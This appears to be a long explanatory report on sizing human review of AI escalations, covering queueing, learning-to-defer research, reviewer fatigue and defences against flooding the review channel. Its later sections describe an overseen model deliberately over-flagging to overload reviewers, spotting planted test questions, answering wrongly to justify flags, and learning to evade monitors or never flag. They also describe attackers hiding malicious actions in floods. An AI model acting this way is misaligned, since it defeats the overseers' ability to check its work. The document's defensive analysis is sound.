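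In practice, an operator should hold every irreversible action for review, without first calculating whether the review is worth its cost. The calculation would give much the same answer. If an error costs $20 million, a $20 review breaks even if it lowers the chance of an error by one in a million. To show that the model's error rate was low enough to skip the reviews, the operator would need about three million audited cases without an error. The operator can relax the rule for actions that closely resemble many reviewed ones, as the agent in the proof does, while still sending some of those to the mentor at random.

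### Dividing labels between people and AI

During training, a human verdict is worth more than the one error it corrects, because it may also improve the model's answers in later cases. Some of the 300 cases that did not justify a $20 review might therefore be worth labeling for training at the same price. The developer then has to decide which examples get human labels and which get cheaper AI labels.

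Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study this choice for a model that must learn the preferences of many different people. An AI predicts which of two replies each person would prefer, and a fixed budget pays for real answers to some of the questions. At each step, their method buys the answer it estimates will help most.

The estimate relies on other models. Let *p* be the AI's probability that the person prefers the first reply, and let *m* be the average probability from three reference models. If the reference models are right, the expected squared error of the AI's label is

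*m*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *m*)*p*²

When the AI gives 0.9 and the reference models also average 0.9, the expected error is 0.09. When the reference models average 0.4 instead, the expected error is 0.49, so the human label is worth more than five times as much. The AI is equally confident in both cases, so a rule based on its confidence alone could not separate them. Comparing the models would still miss an error they all share.

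Two weights then adjust the estimate. The first gives priority to a group the developer has chosen, and the second favours people whose preferences are badly represented by the labels so far. The second weight falls as the labels represent a person better, so the method moves on to others. Without this second weight, the budget could raise average accuracy but leave some people poorly served.

With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, the trained models closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive quality between training only on AI labels and training only on correct labels. However, the researchers simulated buying the labels, and the preferences in the training tests were synthetic.

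People are also the final authority on their own preferences, so a human preference label is correct by definition. On technical questions, the reviewer can be wrong too, so a developer who borrows the method should rank examples by how much the reviewer's label is likely to improve on the AI's.

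## Matching escalations to reviewers' capacity

Reviewers who can handle 1,100 cases a day may still fall far behind when the strong model flags only 1,000 a day on average. If a software release brings 2,000 flagged cases in one day, 900 are still waiting that evening. The reviewers can clear only 100 cases a day beyond the usual 1,000, so they need nine more days to catch up. Smaller bursts occur by chance on ordinary days, and they cause longer delays when the reviewers have little time to spare.

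### How waiting times grow

The wait depends mainly on *utilisation*, written ρ, which is the number of cases that arrive in a period divided by the number the reviewers could complete. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average time before a review starts:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × average review time

Here *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the simplest model, *v* is 1 and a single reviewer handles every case. Adding the review itself to the wait gives these averages for a capacity of 1,100 reviews a day:

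| Flagged cases per day | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 50% | 2.6 minutes | 1 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 14 minutes | 10 |
| 1,090 | 99% | 2.4 hours | 109 |
| 1,100 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Between the second row and the third, 9% more cases make the average case take ten times as long.

The last column follows from *Little's law*, under which the average number of cases in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case spends there. The law holds for any queue that is stable over the long run, so an operator can use it without relying on the rest of the model. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and an average of 400 are open, each case spends an average of 0.4 days, or nearly ten hours, in the system.

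The model treats the whole team as one reviewer who works around the clock and finishes a case every 1.3 minutes. Fifteen or sixteen people who take 20 minutes per case have about the same capacity, but each case then takes 20 minutes to review after its wait. The model also assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that nobody withdraws a case, and that one review settles it.

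Real review times may vary more than the model assumes. If nine reviews in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes 110, the average is still 20 minutes, but *v* is 2.25 and the wait is 63% longer than in the simple model. Bartolucci and Vivo stress that mistakes can also return as new work. If each completed review has a 10% chance of coming back, 1,000 new cases a day require 1,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1,111 reviews, which is more than the team can do.

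Facebook's planners use a simulator instead of a formula because, as Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) explain in *QUEST*, arrivals and staffing change over time, and cases move between queues or reopen. In one simulated plan, adding a queue raised the utilisation of reviewers in Texas from 96.4% to 99.6% and increased the average time to a decision about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds. The researchers also warn that productive hours often fall short of working hours, so a firm that calculates its capacity from the staff rota will probably overestimate it.

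### Escalating less when the queue is long

An operator can apply a stricter standard for escalation as the queue grows. The break-even calculation compares the gain from a review with its price, and a congestion-aware rule also counts the delay that one more case causes for the others.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, developed such a rule for social media. They cite 2023 figures for Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms commonly let an AI classifier keep the posts it scores as safe and remove those it scores as harmful, and reviewers judge the rest. Fixed score cut-offs don't account for how many posts are already waiting for review, and the posts between the cut-offs aren't always the ones where a review helps most.

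Suppose half the posts of type A do 1 unit of harm and half do 1 unit of good, while 30% of type B posts do 10 units of harm and 70% do 10 units of good. The classifier cannot tell posts of the same type apart. Type A is more borderline, but keeping or removing all its posts loses only 0.5 units per post on average. The best blanket decision for type B is to keep everything, which loses an average of 3 units per post, so reviewing a type B post is worth six times as much as reviewing a type A post.

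The rule sends a post for review if

*w* × *r* × *t* ≥ *Q*

where *r* is the expected loss per hour without a review, *t* is the number of hours the post stays in view, *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and *w* is a fixed weight. With *w* = 0.1 and *t* = 40, type A posts go to reviewers only while two or fewer are waiting. Type B posts go while twelve or fewer are waiting.

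The system has to learn *r* from the reviewers' labels, which exist only for reviewed posts and arrive late when the queue is long. Its own earlier decisions therefore determine how late the labels arrive. Lykouris and Weng have the system occasionally send a post to the front of the queue if it is still uncertain whether posts of that type are harmful on average. Only one such post can wait at a time, so these posts never block the queue.

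The benchmark for the rule is an idealised plan with the same reviewing capacity. Once the system has learned enough, its average loss in excess of that plan's grows at most with the square root of the longest time posts stay in view. With AI alone or human review alone, the excess loss can grow in direct proportion to that time. If posts stay up 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on excess loss could rise tenfold under the rule, while the excess loss under either of the other policies could rise 100-fold.

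Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the same idea to a language model that passes questions to an expert. In their main tests, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. One question arrives per round, and the expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds. Ignoring the queue, the system should escalate any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. Their formula gives stricter standards for the last question of a run, when there are no later questions to delay:

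| Cases already waiting | Escalate if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 (queue full) | never |

Here too, only escalated questions get labels, and the labels arrive after the questions have cleared the queue. If the model gets a few answers right by luck at some level of confidence, the system could overestimate its accuracy at that level and stop escalating. It would then receive no more labels there to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by using a low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough labels have come in.

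They prove that the extra cost of learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so a run 100 times as long has only about ten times the total extra cost. No method can do much better in the worst case.

The tests used small Qwen models, which gave 20 answers to each question, and measured confidence by how many of those answers agreed. On medical questions, even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for another. A rule that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning method. The same rule was competitive on mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide to correctness.

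Both papers assume that the reviewer is always right. An operator whose reviewers are right on 72% or 85% of flagged cases would have to use the gain from escalation instead of the loss from the model's error.

Changing the threshold can also push the error rate above its target. In the earlier calibration example, thresholds from 0.99 down to 0.80 met the firm's 3% target, but 0.75 did not. The firm can use 0.90 on quiet days and 0.80 on busy ones, provided that the kinds of question are similar on busy days. It should not lower the threshold to 0.75, even when the queue is long.

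### Assigning cases under individual limits

Sending each case to the best expert fails if one expert is the best at nearly everything. Suppose two reviewers each have time for one more case. On a memory question, the specialist has a 95% chance of being right and the generalist 90%. On the other question, the specialist has a 90% chance and the generalist 60%. If the specialist takes the memory question because it arrived first, the expected number of right answers is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping the two cases raises it to 1.80.

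*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that automates this choice. DeCCaF predicts each expert's chance of being right on each case. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once, with a separate limit on each expert's workload. The operator sets the limits when the batch arrives, so they can change with shifts and holidays. Training needs only one expert's verdict per past case, which is what most firms' records contain.

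In tests, DeCCaF assigned alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications to a classifier and nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better than an earlier assignment method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than random assignment. Real analysts may be less predictable than simulated ones. The experiments also fixed in advance how many cases each analyst would receive, so they don't show how many cases to escalate.

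Alves and colleagues point out that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and then look worse than their peers in a performance review. They suggest giving everyone some randomly selected cases, which would also supply data for retraining the system.

### How fatigue affects reviewers

Reviewers may also get worse during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms in a workshop. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases early in the morning but only 71.7% late in the morning, an increase from 173 to 283 false alarms per 1,000 healthy cases.

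Mou and colleagues also analysed records of people labelling simple pictures. They found nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. These nine were identified by their decline, so they don't show how common it is.

The radiologists' extra mistakes were false alarms, so fatigue doesn't necessarily make a reviewer approve everything. A tired security engineer might instead reject sound changes. Neither study involved checking an AI's work.

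A system can allow for reviewers' fatigue in two ways when it assigns cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) tracks how many cases a person has already handled and assumes a curve for the decline in accuracy. Mou and colleagues' system checks whether the expert's recent verdicts were right and sends fewer cases when the expert is doing badly, without assuming a particular curve. In tests with simulated experts, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real image labellers, Mou and colleagues' system did better than one that ignored time.

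That approach requires someone to verify verdicts quickly, which is rarely possible for difficult flagged cases. The software firm could instead mix cases with known answers into every shift. To reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75%, it would need about 250 of these cases from each half of the shift, which it could collect over several weeks.

A long queue can lower the quality of review even if nobody is tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers with a backlog have good reason to check fewer AI outputs and spend less time on each, because every minute delays other work. Suppose 25% of flagged answers contain errors that reviewers can find by reading, another 5% contain errors that they can't, and each ten minutes of review halves the remaining detectable errors. After 20 minutes per case, about 11% of answers still contain an undetected error. Ten-minute reviews would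 double the team's capacity but leave errors in 17.5% of answers, or about 62 more per 1,000 cases.

### A model of one tiring reviewer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation to study how many of an AI agent's actions should be escalated to a reviewer who tires. The agent proposes actions such as deleting files or deploying code. A guard program, which combines fixed rules with a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions at or above a threshold go to a person.

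Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Turan deliberately weighted the set towards hard cases, such as a disguised command to delete files or an alarming command that is harmless. To see whether such labels are a matter of opinion, Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of three reviewers. The three roles agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One role marked 87 actions safe and another only 45.

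The guard could not separate the dangerous actions from the safe ones. To catch every dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly every safe one as well, so the result depends heavily on the reviewer. Turan assumes that after *n* reviews the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, catches half the dangerous ones at the 50th, and catches only one in five from the 65th onwards.

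| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse because reviewing safe actions uses up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. But Turan acknowledges that the fatigue in this model is an assumption, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. Reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh and can recover from fatigue after a break.

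Neither 64% nor 72% would be a good target for operators, because both figures depend on the simulation's having one reviewer and a far higher share of dangerous actions (two-thirds of the 125) than most agents would produce. If five people with *C* = 25 shared the 125 actions equally, none of them would tire, and in this model escalating everything would catch every dangerous action. The simulation is better evidence for sharing the work among more people, or limiting the length of each session, than for any particular escalation rate.

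Turan also simulated a flood in which an attacker hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. One guard escalates 88% of harmless actions and the other escalates 26%. The reviewer again tires after 25 reviews.

| Harmless actions before the malicious one | Chance that the reviewer approves it, 88% guard | Chance that the reviewer approves it, 26% guard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 0% |
| 110 | about 80% | 10% |
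| 250 | about 80% | about 80% |

The 26% guard delayed the failure but did not prevent it. Turan calls the policy load-aware, but in this test it only has a higher fixed threshold. The test also covers only malicious actions that reach the reviewer. A higher threshold lets more dangerous actions run without review, and those are not in the table.

### What to do when the queue is full

If the model flags 1,300 cases a day and the team can review 1,100, the operator needs a default action for the other 200. The operator can hold them, refuse them, let them through, or use a cheaper check, such as a second model.

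| Default action | Result for 200 surplus cases a day | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | After five days, 1,000 cases are waiting and a new one waits about 22 hours | Irreversible actions, and overloads that will soon end |
| Refuse | 200 customers a day get no answer | Questions where a wrong answer is worse than none |
| Let through | About 60 wrong answers a day, if 30% are wrong as in the running example | Questions where mistakes are cheap and easy to correct |
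| Cheaper check | About 30 wrong answers a day if the check catches half the errors, plus some right answers wrongly rejected | Cases on which the operator has tested the check |

Holding works only if the overload ends. If it continues, the operator must hire reviewers, flag fewer cases or switch to another default.

Choosing which 200 cases go unreviewed can matter more than choosing the default. In the running example, reviewing some flagged cases corrects only about one answer in 60, so letting 200 of those through unreviewed loses about three corrections a day. If the operator instead skips whichever cases arrive after the queue has filled, it also loses some of the most valuable reviews.

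Both congestion-aware rules let cases that exceed reviewers' capacity through without review. Saketos and colleagues' system sends out the model's answer when the queue is full. In Lykouris and Weng's system, the classifier's decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. This is reasonable for a post that the platform can remove later, but not for making a payment or deleting a database.

The fraud tests by Alves and colleagues show how the best default depends on costs. The table gives the cost of errors per 100 alerts, where one missed fraud costs 1. The cost of refusing everyone implies that about 16 of every 100 alerts were real fraud, so approving every application would cost about 16.

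| Cost of refusing an honest customer | Refuse all | Let all through | Classifier decides all | Analysts and classifier, assigned by DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.96 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 0.057 | 4.79 | 16 | 4.58 | 3.4 |
| 0.285 | 23.95 | 16 | 14.08 | 10.2 |

When refusing an honest customer costs little, refusing everyone is as good as using the classifier. In the last row, refusing everyone is worse than letting every application through. The classifier is never worse than the better of these two policies, but its advantage is small in the first two rows. An operator should therefore compare a cheaper check with simply refusing before paying to build the check.

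Some training methods let a classifier neglect the hard cases that experts will handle, which may make it a poor fallback. Alves and colleagues avoid this because the classifier would do badly on those cases if the experts were unavailable. A firm that lets surplus cases through without review should judge the strong model by its accuracy on flagged cases, which the blind test of the next tier already measures.

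### Checking 722 mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors. It is too early to know how many of those results are correct.

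If an expert needs 40 hours to check a manuscript by reading it, checking all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work for one person, and few people are qualified to check any particular result. A formal proof removes the longest part of the work, but an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the manuscript's claim, that its definitions are the usual ones, and that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. Software also cannot judge whether the result is new or interesting.

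If those checks take four hours each and half the manuscripts have formal proofs, the total falls to 15,884 hours, 91% of it spent on manuscripts without formal proofs. Producing formal proofs for more manuscripts would therefore save far more expert time than speeding up the checks on those that already have them.

Withholding an unchecked theorem usually does little harm, because few people need it urgently. OpenAI instead released the unchecked results with a warning. That is a reasonable default as long as both mathematicians and the developers who collect training data keep treating those results as unchecked.

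## Protecting the escalation channel from deliberate flooding

*Flooding* means deliberately causing so many escalations that reviewers reach real problems late or approve them without looking. An attacker's gain depends largely on what the operator does by default with the surplus cases. The attacker can get a harmful action past review if the operator lets these cases through, and can still keep everyone else from getting an answer if the operator holds or refuses them.

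### Who might flood the channel

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) examined human oversight as a security team would examine software, mapping the paths along which information travels and looking for ways to misuse them. Their checklist of six threats includes denial of service, which means making a system unusable, for example by overloading it. In their map, users can affect the overseers through the AI system and also by sending them reports directly. An operator who protects only the queue of flagged cases therefore leaves the direct reporting route unprotected.

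These users may be people or other computer systems. A person needs accounts, which each take some effort to create. An automated agent can send cases much faster, and a fault may cause it to do so without anyone intending harm. Some agents can also launch sub-agents, so an agent could get around a limit of five cases by launching ten sub-agents that send five cases each. The limit should therefore apply to the person or organisation responsible for all of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also recommends limiting how many sub-agents can run at once.

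Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* that an expert paid per case could profit if an accomplice steered more cases to them.

The overseen model could also flood the channel by abstaining too often. Its flags would be on questions from ordinary customers, so limits on customers would not stop it.

### More cases, or longer ones

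A flood can consist of more cases or of cases that each take longer to review. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan looked for both in 12 countries in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026). They use "flooding" for any surge from AI agents that strains a service, including unintended surges. They started with 2,288 candidate services and kept 84 cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or another reputable source had attributed a change in demand to AI.

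Of the 84 cases, 50 (60%) involved more requests, 76 (90%) involved more complex requests, and 42 involved both. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most of the people involved acted in good faith, but a few cases were organised campaigns, including mass freedom-of-information requests and challenges to voter registrations.

The data cannot show how much of the extra demand AI caused, and in some services the rise began before ChatGPT. Officials can also recognise AI-written text more easily than they can attribute a rise in the number of requests to AI, so the 90% figure may overstate how common longer requests are compared with increases in their number.

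Both kinds of flood use up the same reviewer time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines the load on reviewers as the number of cases multiplied by the time each one takes. The software firm's team can review 1,100 cases a day at 20 minutes each. If the average case takes 30 minutes, the team can review only 733, so the usual 1,000 flags leave 267 cases unreviewed every day. A limit on the number of cases would not detect this because the number stays the same, so the operator needs to track review time as well.

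### Machine-written reports to curl

The best-documented example in software is curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, the project received seven security reports within 16 hours in January 2026. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February.

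The junk went away, but the number of reports kept rising. In April, Stenberg, who leads the project, put the rate at about double that of 2025, with 15% to 16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). He counted seven reports in one week, one of which was confirmed (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*). By late May, more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and most were long and detailed (Stenberg, *curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). In June, he listed 18 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced, five more than a week earlier (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*).

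It is unclear how much ending payments improved the reports, because AI tools were improving at the same time. There is also no sign that anyone meant to overload the project. But its experience shows that filtering out AI-written submissions has limits, because almost every report now involves AI and such a filter would also reject the real vulnerabilities.

Trusting the AI's own label would not work either. When someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours' work Stenberg and his colleagues accepted only one.

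### Limits per source

Suppose the software firm receives 5,000 extra flags from 20 sources in one day, on top of the usual 1,000 from 1,000 different customers. Its team can review 1,100. If the extra flags are mixed evenly with the genuine ones and the team reviews them in order of arrival, it will reach 1,100 ÷ 6,000, or about 18%, of each, which includes 183 genuine flags. If the attackers send theirs just after midnight, ahead of the genuine ones, the team may not review any genuine flags that day.

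With a limit of five cases per source, the 20 attackers can submit only 100 cases. Together with the 1,000 genuine cases, that is exactly as many as the team can review in a day. But if the attackers spread the same 5,000 cases over 2,000 sources, each source sends only two or three, and the limit blocks none of them.

| Flood | Limit per source | Flood cases admitted | Genuine cases reviewed, out of 1,000 |
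|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sources | None | 5,000 | 183 |
| 20 sources | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 sources | 5 | 5,000 | 183 |
| 2,000 sources | 1 | 2,000 | 367 |

Even in the second row, the team has no time to spare, so a flood lasting weeks would still cause long delays. The firm could lower the limit to two, which would admit only 40 flood cases.

Limits also block honest customers who have many questions. If ten large customers sent 20 genuine flags each, a limit of five per customer would turn away 150 of those 200 cases. People who share an account or a network address would be blocked in the same way.

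The team could instead take one case from each source in turn until the day's reviews run out. With the ten large customers and 20 attackers, this would cover 900 genuine cases, compared with 850 under the limit of five. With no fixed limit, the large customers would also get all their cases reviewed on quiet days. But this approach would do no better than a limit of one against 2,000 sources.

The operator has to check customers' identities to stop attackers from opening many accounts. Naito argues that identity checks and a per-account limit are both needed, because people respond to a limit alone by opening more accounts, and identity checks alone don't reduce the number of cases. The checks take staff time, reduce customers' privacy, and exclude people who lack suitable documents or have good reason to report a problem anonymously.

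### Near-duplicates, separate queues and random selection

Grouping similar cases can help when limits on sources don't. If the 5,000 flags are variations on 50 texts, the team can review two from each group, or 100 cases in all, whether the flags came from 20 sources or 2,000. Grouping would help curl somewhat, since Stenberg reports that detailed duplicates now arrive easily. However, an attacker can use a language model to make each text look different.

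Reviewers should not decide a whole group of similar cases by checking two of them. An attacker could hide one malicious file among 99 harmless ones that resemble it, and reviewers who approved the whole group would approve that file too. The operator should hold the remaining cases or check them by other means. A large group may also form without an attack, for example when many customers run into the same fault, and its size is then a reason to review it sooner.

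Separate queues protect the cases that could do the most damage. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 genuine flags concern irreversible actions, and all 5,000 flood cases concern minor questions. In a single queue, the team would review about 37 of those 200. If the firm reserves 300 reviews a day for irreversible actions and gives any it doesn't use to the other queue, the team will review all 200, plus about 124 of the other 800 genuine flags.

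A protected queue for irreversible actions makes people with minor questions wait longer. The operator should assign cases to queues by what the proposed action can do, such as delete files or send money, rather than by its description, because an attacker can write any description. The protected queue also needs its own limit on cases from each source, since an attacker may learn to propose irreversible actions.

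Reserving some reviews for randomly chosen cases prevents anyone from taking every review by arriving first. If the firm reserves 110 of its 1,100 reviews and draws them from all 6,000 flagged cases, they will include about 18 genuine ones. That helps few customers, but the firm can use the sample to judge what kind of surge it is facing. On an ordinary day, 110 randomly chosen flags would include about 33 wrong answers. If the extra flags are all harmless, the sample would include only five or six wrong answers.

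This reserve uses some reviews that could have gone to more valuable cases, but the operator should maintain both it and the random audit of unflagged cases during a flood. The attacker might want the operator to drop the audit or escalate fewer cases, because a harmful answer could then get through without being flagged.

### A cost for submitting

Charging for each escalated case makes flooding expensive. With a refundable deposit of $10 per case, an attacker who sent 5,000 cases would lose $50,000 if reviewers found all of them frivolous. Honest customers would usually get their deposits back, but they would still need the money up front.

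Naito objects to charging money for submissions because some submitters have thousands of times more of it than others, whereas everyone's time is limited. He considers making an identified person wait before each submission that exceeds ordinary limits. If each wait took two hours, an attacker who hired people at $30 an hour to do the waiting would still pay $300,000 to submit 5,000 cases.

Someone will accept a wait if they expect the submission to be worth more to them than the time it takes. Waiting therefore discourages submissions that are worth little individually but hardly affects valuable ones. In one of Naito's examples, each case is worth $10,000 and is complex enough to double the waiting time. The basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter such a submission. Waiting also places a heavy burden on people with disabilities or in remote places. Naito presents it only to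 show that this kind of deterrent is possible and does not recommend it as it stands.

Schmitz and colleagues found that governments responded with friction, such as access restrictions, in 14 of the 84 cases studied. Such measures are quick to introduce, but they disproportionately deter poorer people and those less comfortable with computers. They also may not stop a determined attacker or shorten each request.

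Customers ask the questions, but the model decides which ones to flag, so if the firm charged for each flag, customers would pay for the model's uncertainty. It is fairer to charge only for questions beyond a generous free allowance.

### Capping the load

Naito's proposal, also called Flow-by-Flow, puts a cap on the total time reviewers spend instead of the number of cases they receive. It also estimates how demanding each case will be from features that software can count, such as pages, files and references. The estimate for a case is

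*S* = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × …

where each *x* is the case's count divided by the median count in past cases, and each *w* is a weight that the operator fits to records of review times. With all weights equal to 1, a case with twice the usual number of pages, three times the usual number of files and half the usual number of references scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Because counts below the median are treated as 1, a short list of references cannot make up for a long text.

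Ordinary cases from people within their allowance go straight to the queue. Others face an added burden, such as waiting, that increases with *S*. Reviewers work through the queue until the day's review hours run out, then leave the rest for the next day.

The score does not depend on a case's content. An AI judging the content could make mistakes, and attackers could learn to satisfy it, while people judging it would use up the time that the system is meant to protect. Counting several features also makes the score harder to evade, since a limit on the number of cases alone encourages people to put more into each one.

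The cap ensures that reviewers never have to rush to fit too much work into a day. The queue can still get long, so the operator has to admit fewer cases or refuse some when cases need more review hours than the cap allows.

Naito simulated 30 years of steady growth in submissions. The full design delayed the first overload by a median of three years compared with only hiring and training reviewers, and it did better in 91% of runs. But if people learned to get around the score within about six years, it did better in fewer than half. Naito assumed all the growth rates and effects, and nobody has tested the complete score against real review times. Because the simulation modeled steady growth, it is also weak evidence of how the design would handle a sudden attack.

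A high score is a poor reason to refuse a flagged case, because complicated cases often need an expert. The software firm could instead send high-scoring cases to a separate queue with its own share of reviewer hours, so that a flood of them would delay only other cases in that queue.

### Hardened routers and deferral rules

Tests have shown that specially crafted inputs can sharply raise the share of cases a system sends to its costlier tier. To defend against this, researchers have tried filtering out suspicious inputs and making the escalation rule harder to influence.

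*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for routers, the programs that decide whether a cheap or an expensive model answers a question. A trained classifier compares each new question with several known ordinary ones and decides whether each pair is of the same kind. The question goes through if most of the pairs match. The researchers report that the filter detected every existing attack they tested and wrongly stopped fewer than 2.5% of ordinary questions on average.

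At a 2.5% error rate, the filter would wrongly stop 250 of the software firm's 10,000 daily questions. If another 100 were real attacks and it caught them all, about 70% of the questions it stopped would come from honest users. The firm should therefore send stopped questions to a separate queue with a limited number of reviews instead of refusing them. It should also measure the error rate on difficult questions, which most need review, because the rate could be higher there than on ordinary ones. Attackers who know about the filter may find ways around it that the tests did not include.

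Montreuil and colleagues took the other approach with SARD, a method that trains the rule for assigning cases so that small changes to an input have little effect on the rule's scores. They compared it with a standard rule on pictures from 100 categories, using a classifier and three simulated experts, one of them weak.

| | Standard rule | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 72.8% | 67.0% |
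| Manipulation that misdirects cases generally | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Manipulation that sends cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Hardening the rule lowered the whole system's accuracy by 5.8 points in normal use and raised it by 32.6 points under general manipulation. If only that kind of attack occurs, the hardened version, SARD, has higher overall accuracy when attackers manipulate more than 5.8 ÷ (5.8 + 32.6), or about 15%, of cases. An operator who expects fewer attacks might do better with the standard rule and a way to switch to SARD when an attack begins.

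SARD lost much less accuracy in normal use on other tasks. It predicted house prices as accurately as the standard rule without manipulation, and its error hardly rose under attack. It lost half a point in normal use when detecting objects in pictures, but scored 39.0 under general manipulation, compared with 9.7 for the standard rule. None of these tests involved text or human reviewers, and they measured accuracy rather than queue length, so an operator would have to repeat them on its own cases.

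### When the model itself abstains too often

Suppose the firm's model begins to flag 3,000 of its 10,000 daily questions instead of 1,000. The cause is probably harder questions or an update that made the model more cautious, since models differ widely in how readily they escalate. But the model may also be trying to overload the reviewers.

Three comparisons can help distinguish a change in the model from a change in the questions. For these, the firm needs to keep the previous version of the model and, say, 500 old questions, 10% of which the model used to flag.

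| | The model has changed | The questions are harder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the old questions that the new version flags | Rises to about 30% | Stays near 10% |
| Share of today's questions that the previous version flags | Stays near 10% | Rises to about 30% |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Falls, for example from 30% to 12% | Stays near 30% |

In most samples of 500 old questions, chance would move the first figure by less than three points, so a rise to 30% would be unmistakable. The third comparison works only for cases that the model flags because it doubts its answer, not for those it flags because the supervisor cannot check them.

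A model flooding the channel on purpose might recognise the old questions and flag them at the usual rate. It could also give wrong answers deliberately to make its flags look justified. The firm should mix the old questions into normal traffic, replace them from time to time, and check whether the previous version can answer the flagged questions correctly.

Penalising the model for abstaining, to deter flooding, can also suppress honest flags. If training penalises an error four times as heavily as a flag, then under Chow's rule the model should flag cases where its chance of being right is below 75%. Doubling the penalty for a flag lowers that threshold to 50%. The model would then answer cases where it has a 60% chance of being right, and for every 400 of them, about 160 wrong answers would reach customers without expert review.

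The effect is worse when the supervisor cannot check the answer and so cannot penalise errors. Even a tiny penalty for flagging then teaches the model never to flag, like the agent in the Oversight Game whose human always trusted it.

Penalising only the flags that turn out to be unnecessary doesn't solve this. In the running example, the model was right in 700 of the 1,000 cases it flagged, and penalising those flags would also discourage the ones that caught errors in the other 300.

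A better method is to train the model to report its confidence accurately and let the operator decide which cases to escalate. The developer can penalise the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time and states 0.7, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it states 0.4 to get more cases escalated, the penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.30. The penalty removes the reward for exaggerating doubt, but it works only on questions with known answers.

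This training should use different questions from those used to detect over-abstention. Reid and colleagues advise keeping safety monitors' scores out of the training reward, because a model trained on them may learn to evade the monitors. They also recommend tracking how long cases wait, how often reviewers overrule the system and how many planted errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors on a quiet day but only 60% when the queue is long, the extra flags are already weakening review, whatever caused them.

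Until the cause is clear, the firm can return to the previous version of the model. If it has to keep the new one, it can have a different model rank the 3,000 flags, send reviewers the most urgent ones and a random share of the rest, and hold any irreversible action that nobody has reviewed. It should not automatically let through the flags reviewers can't get to, because a model could then evade review by flagging more.
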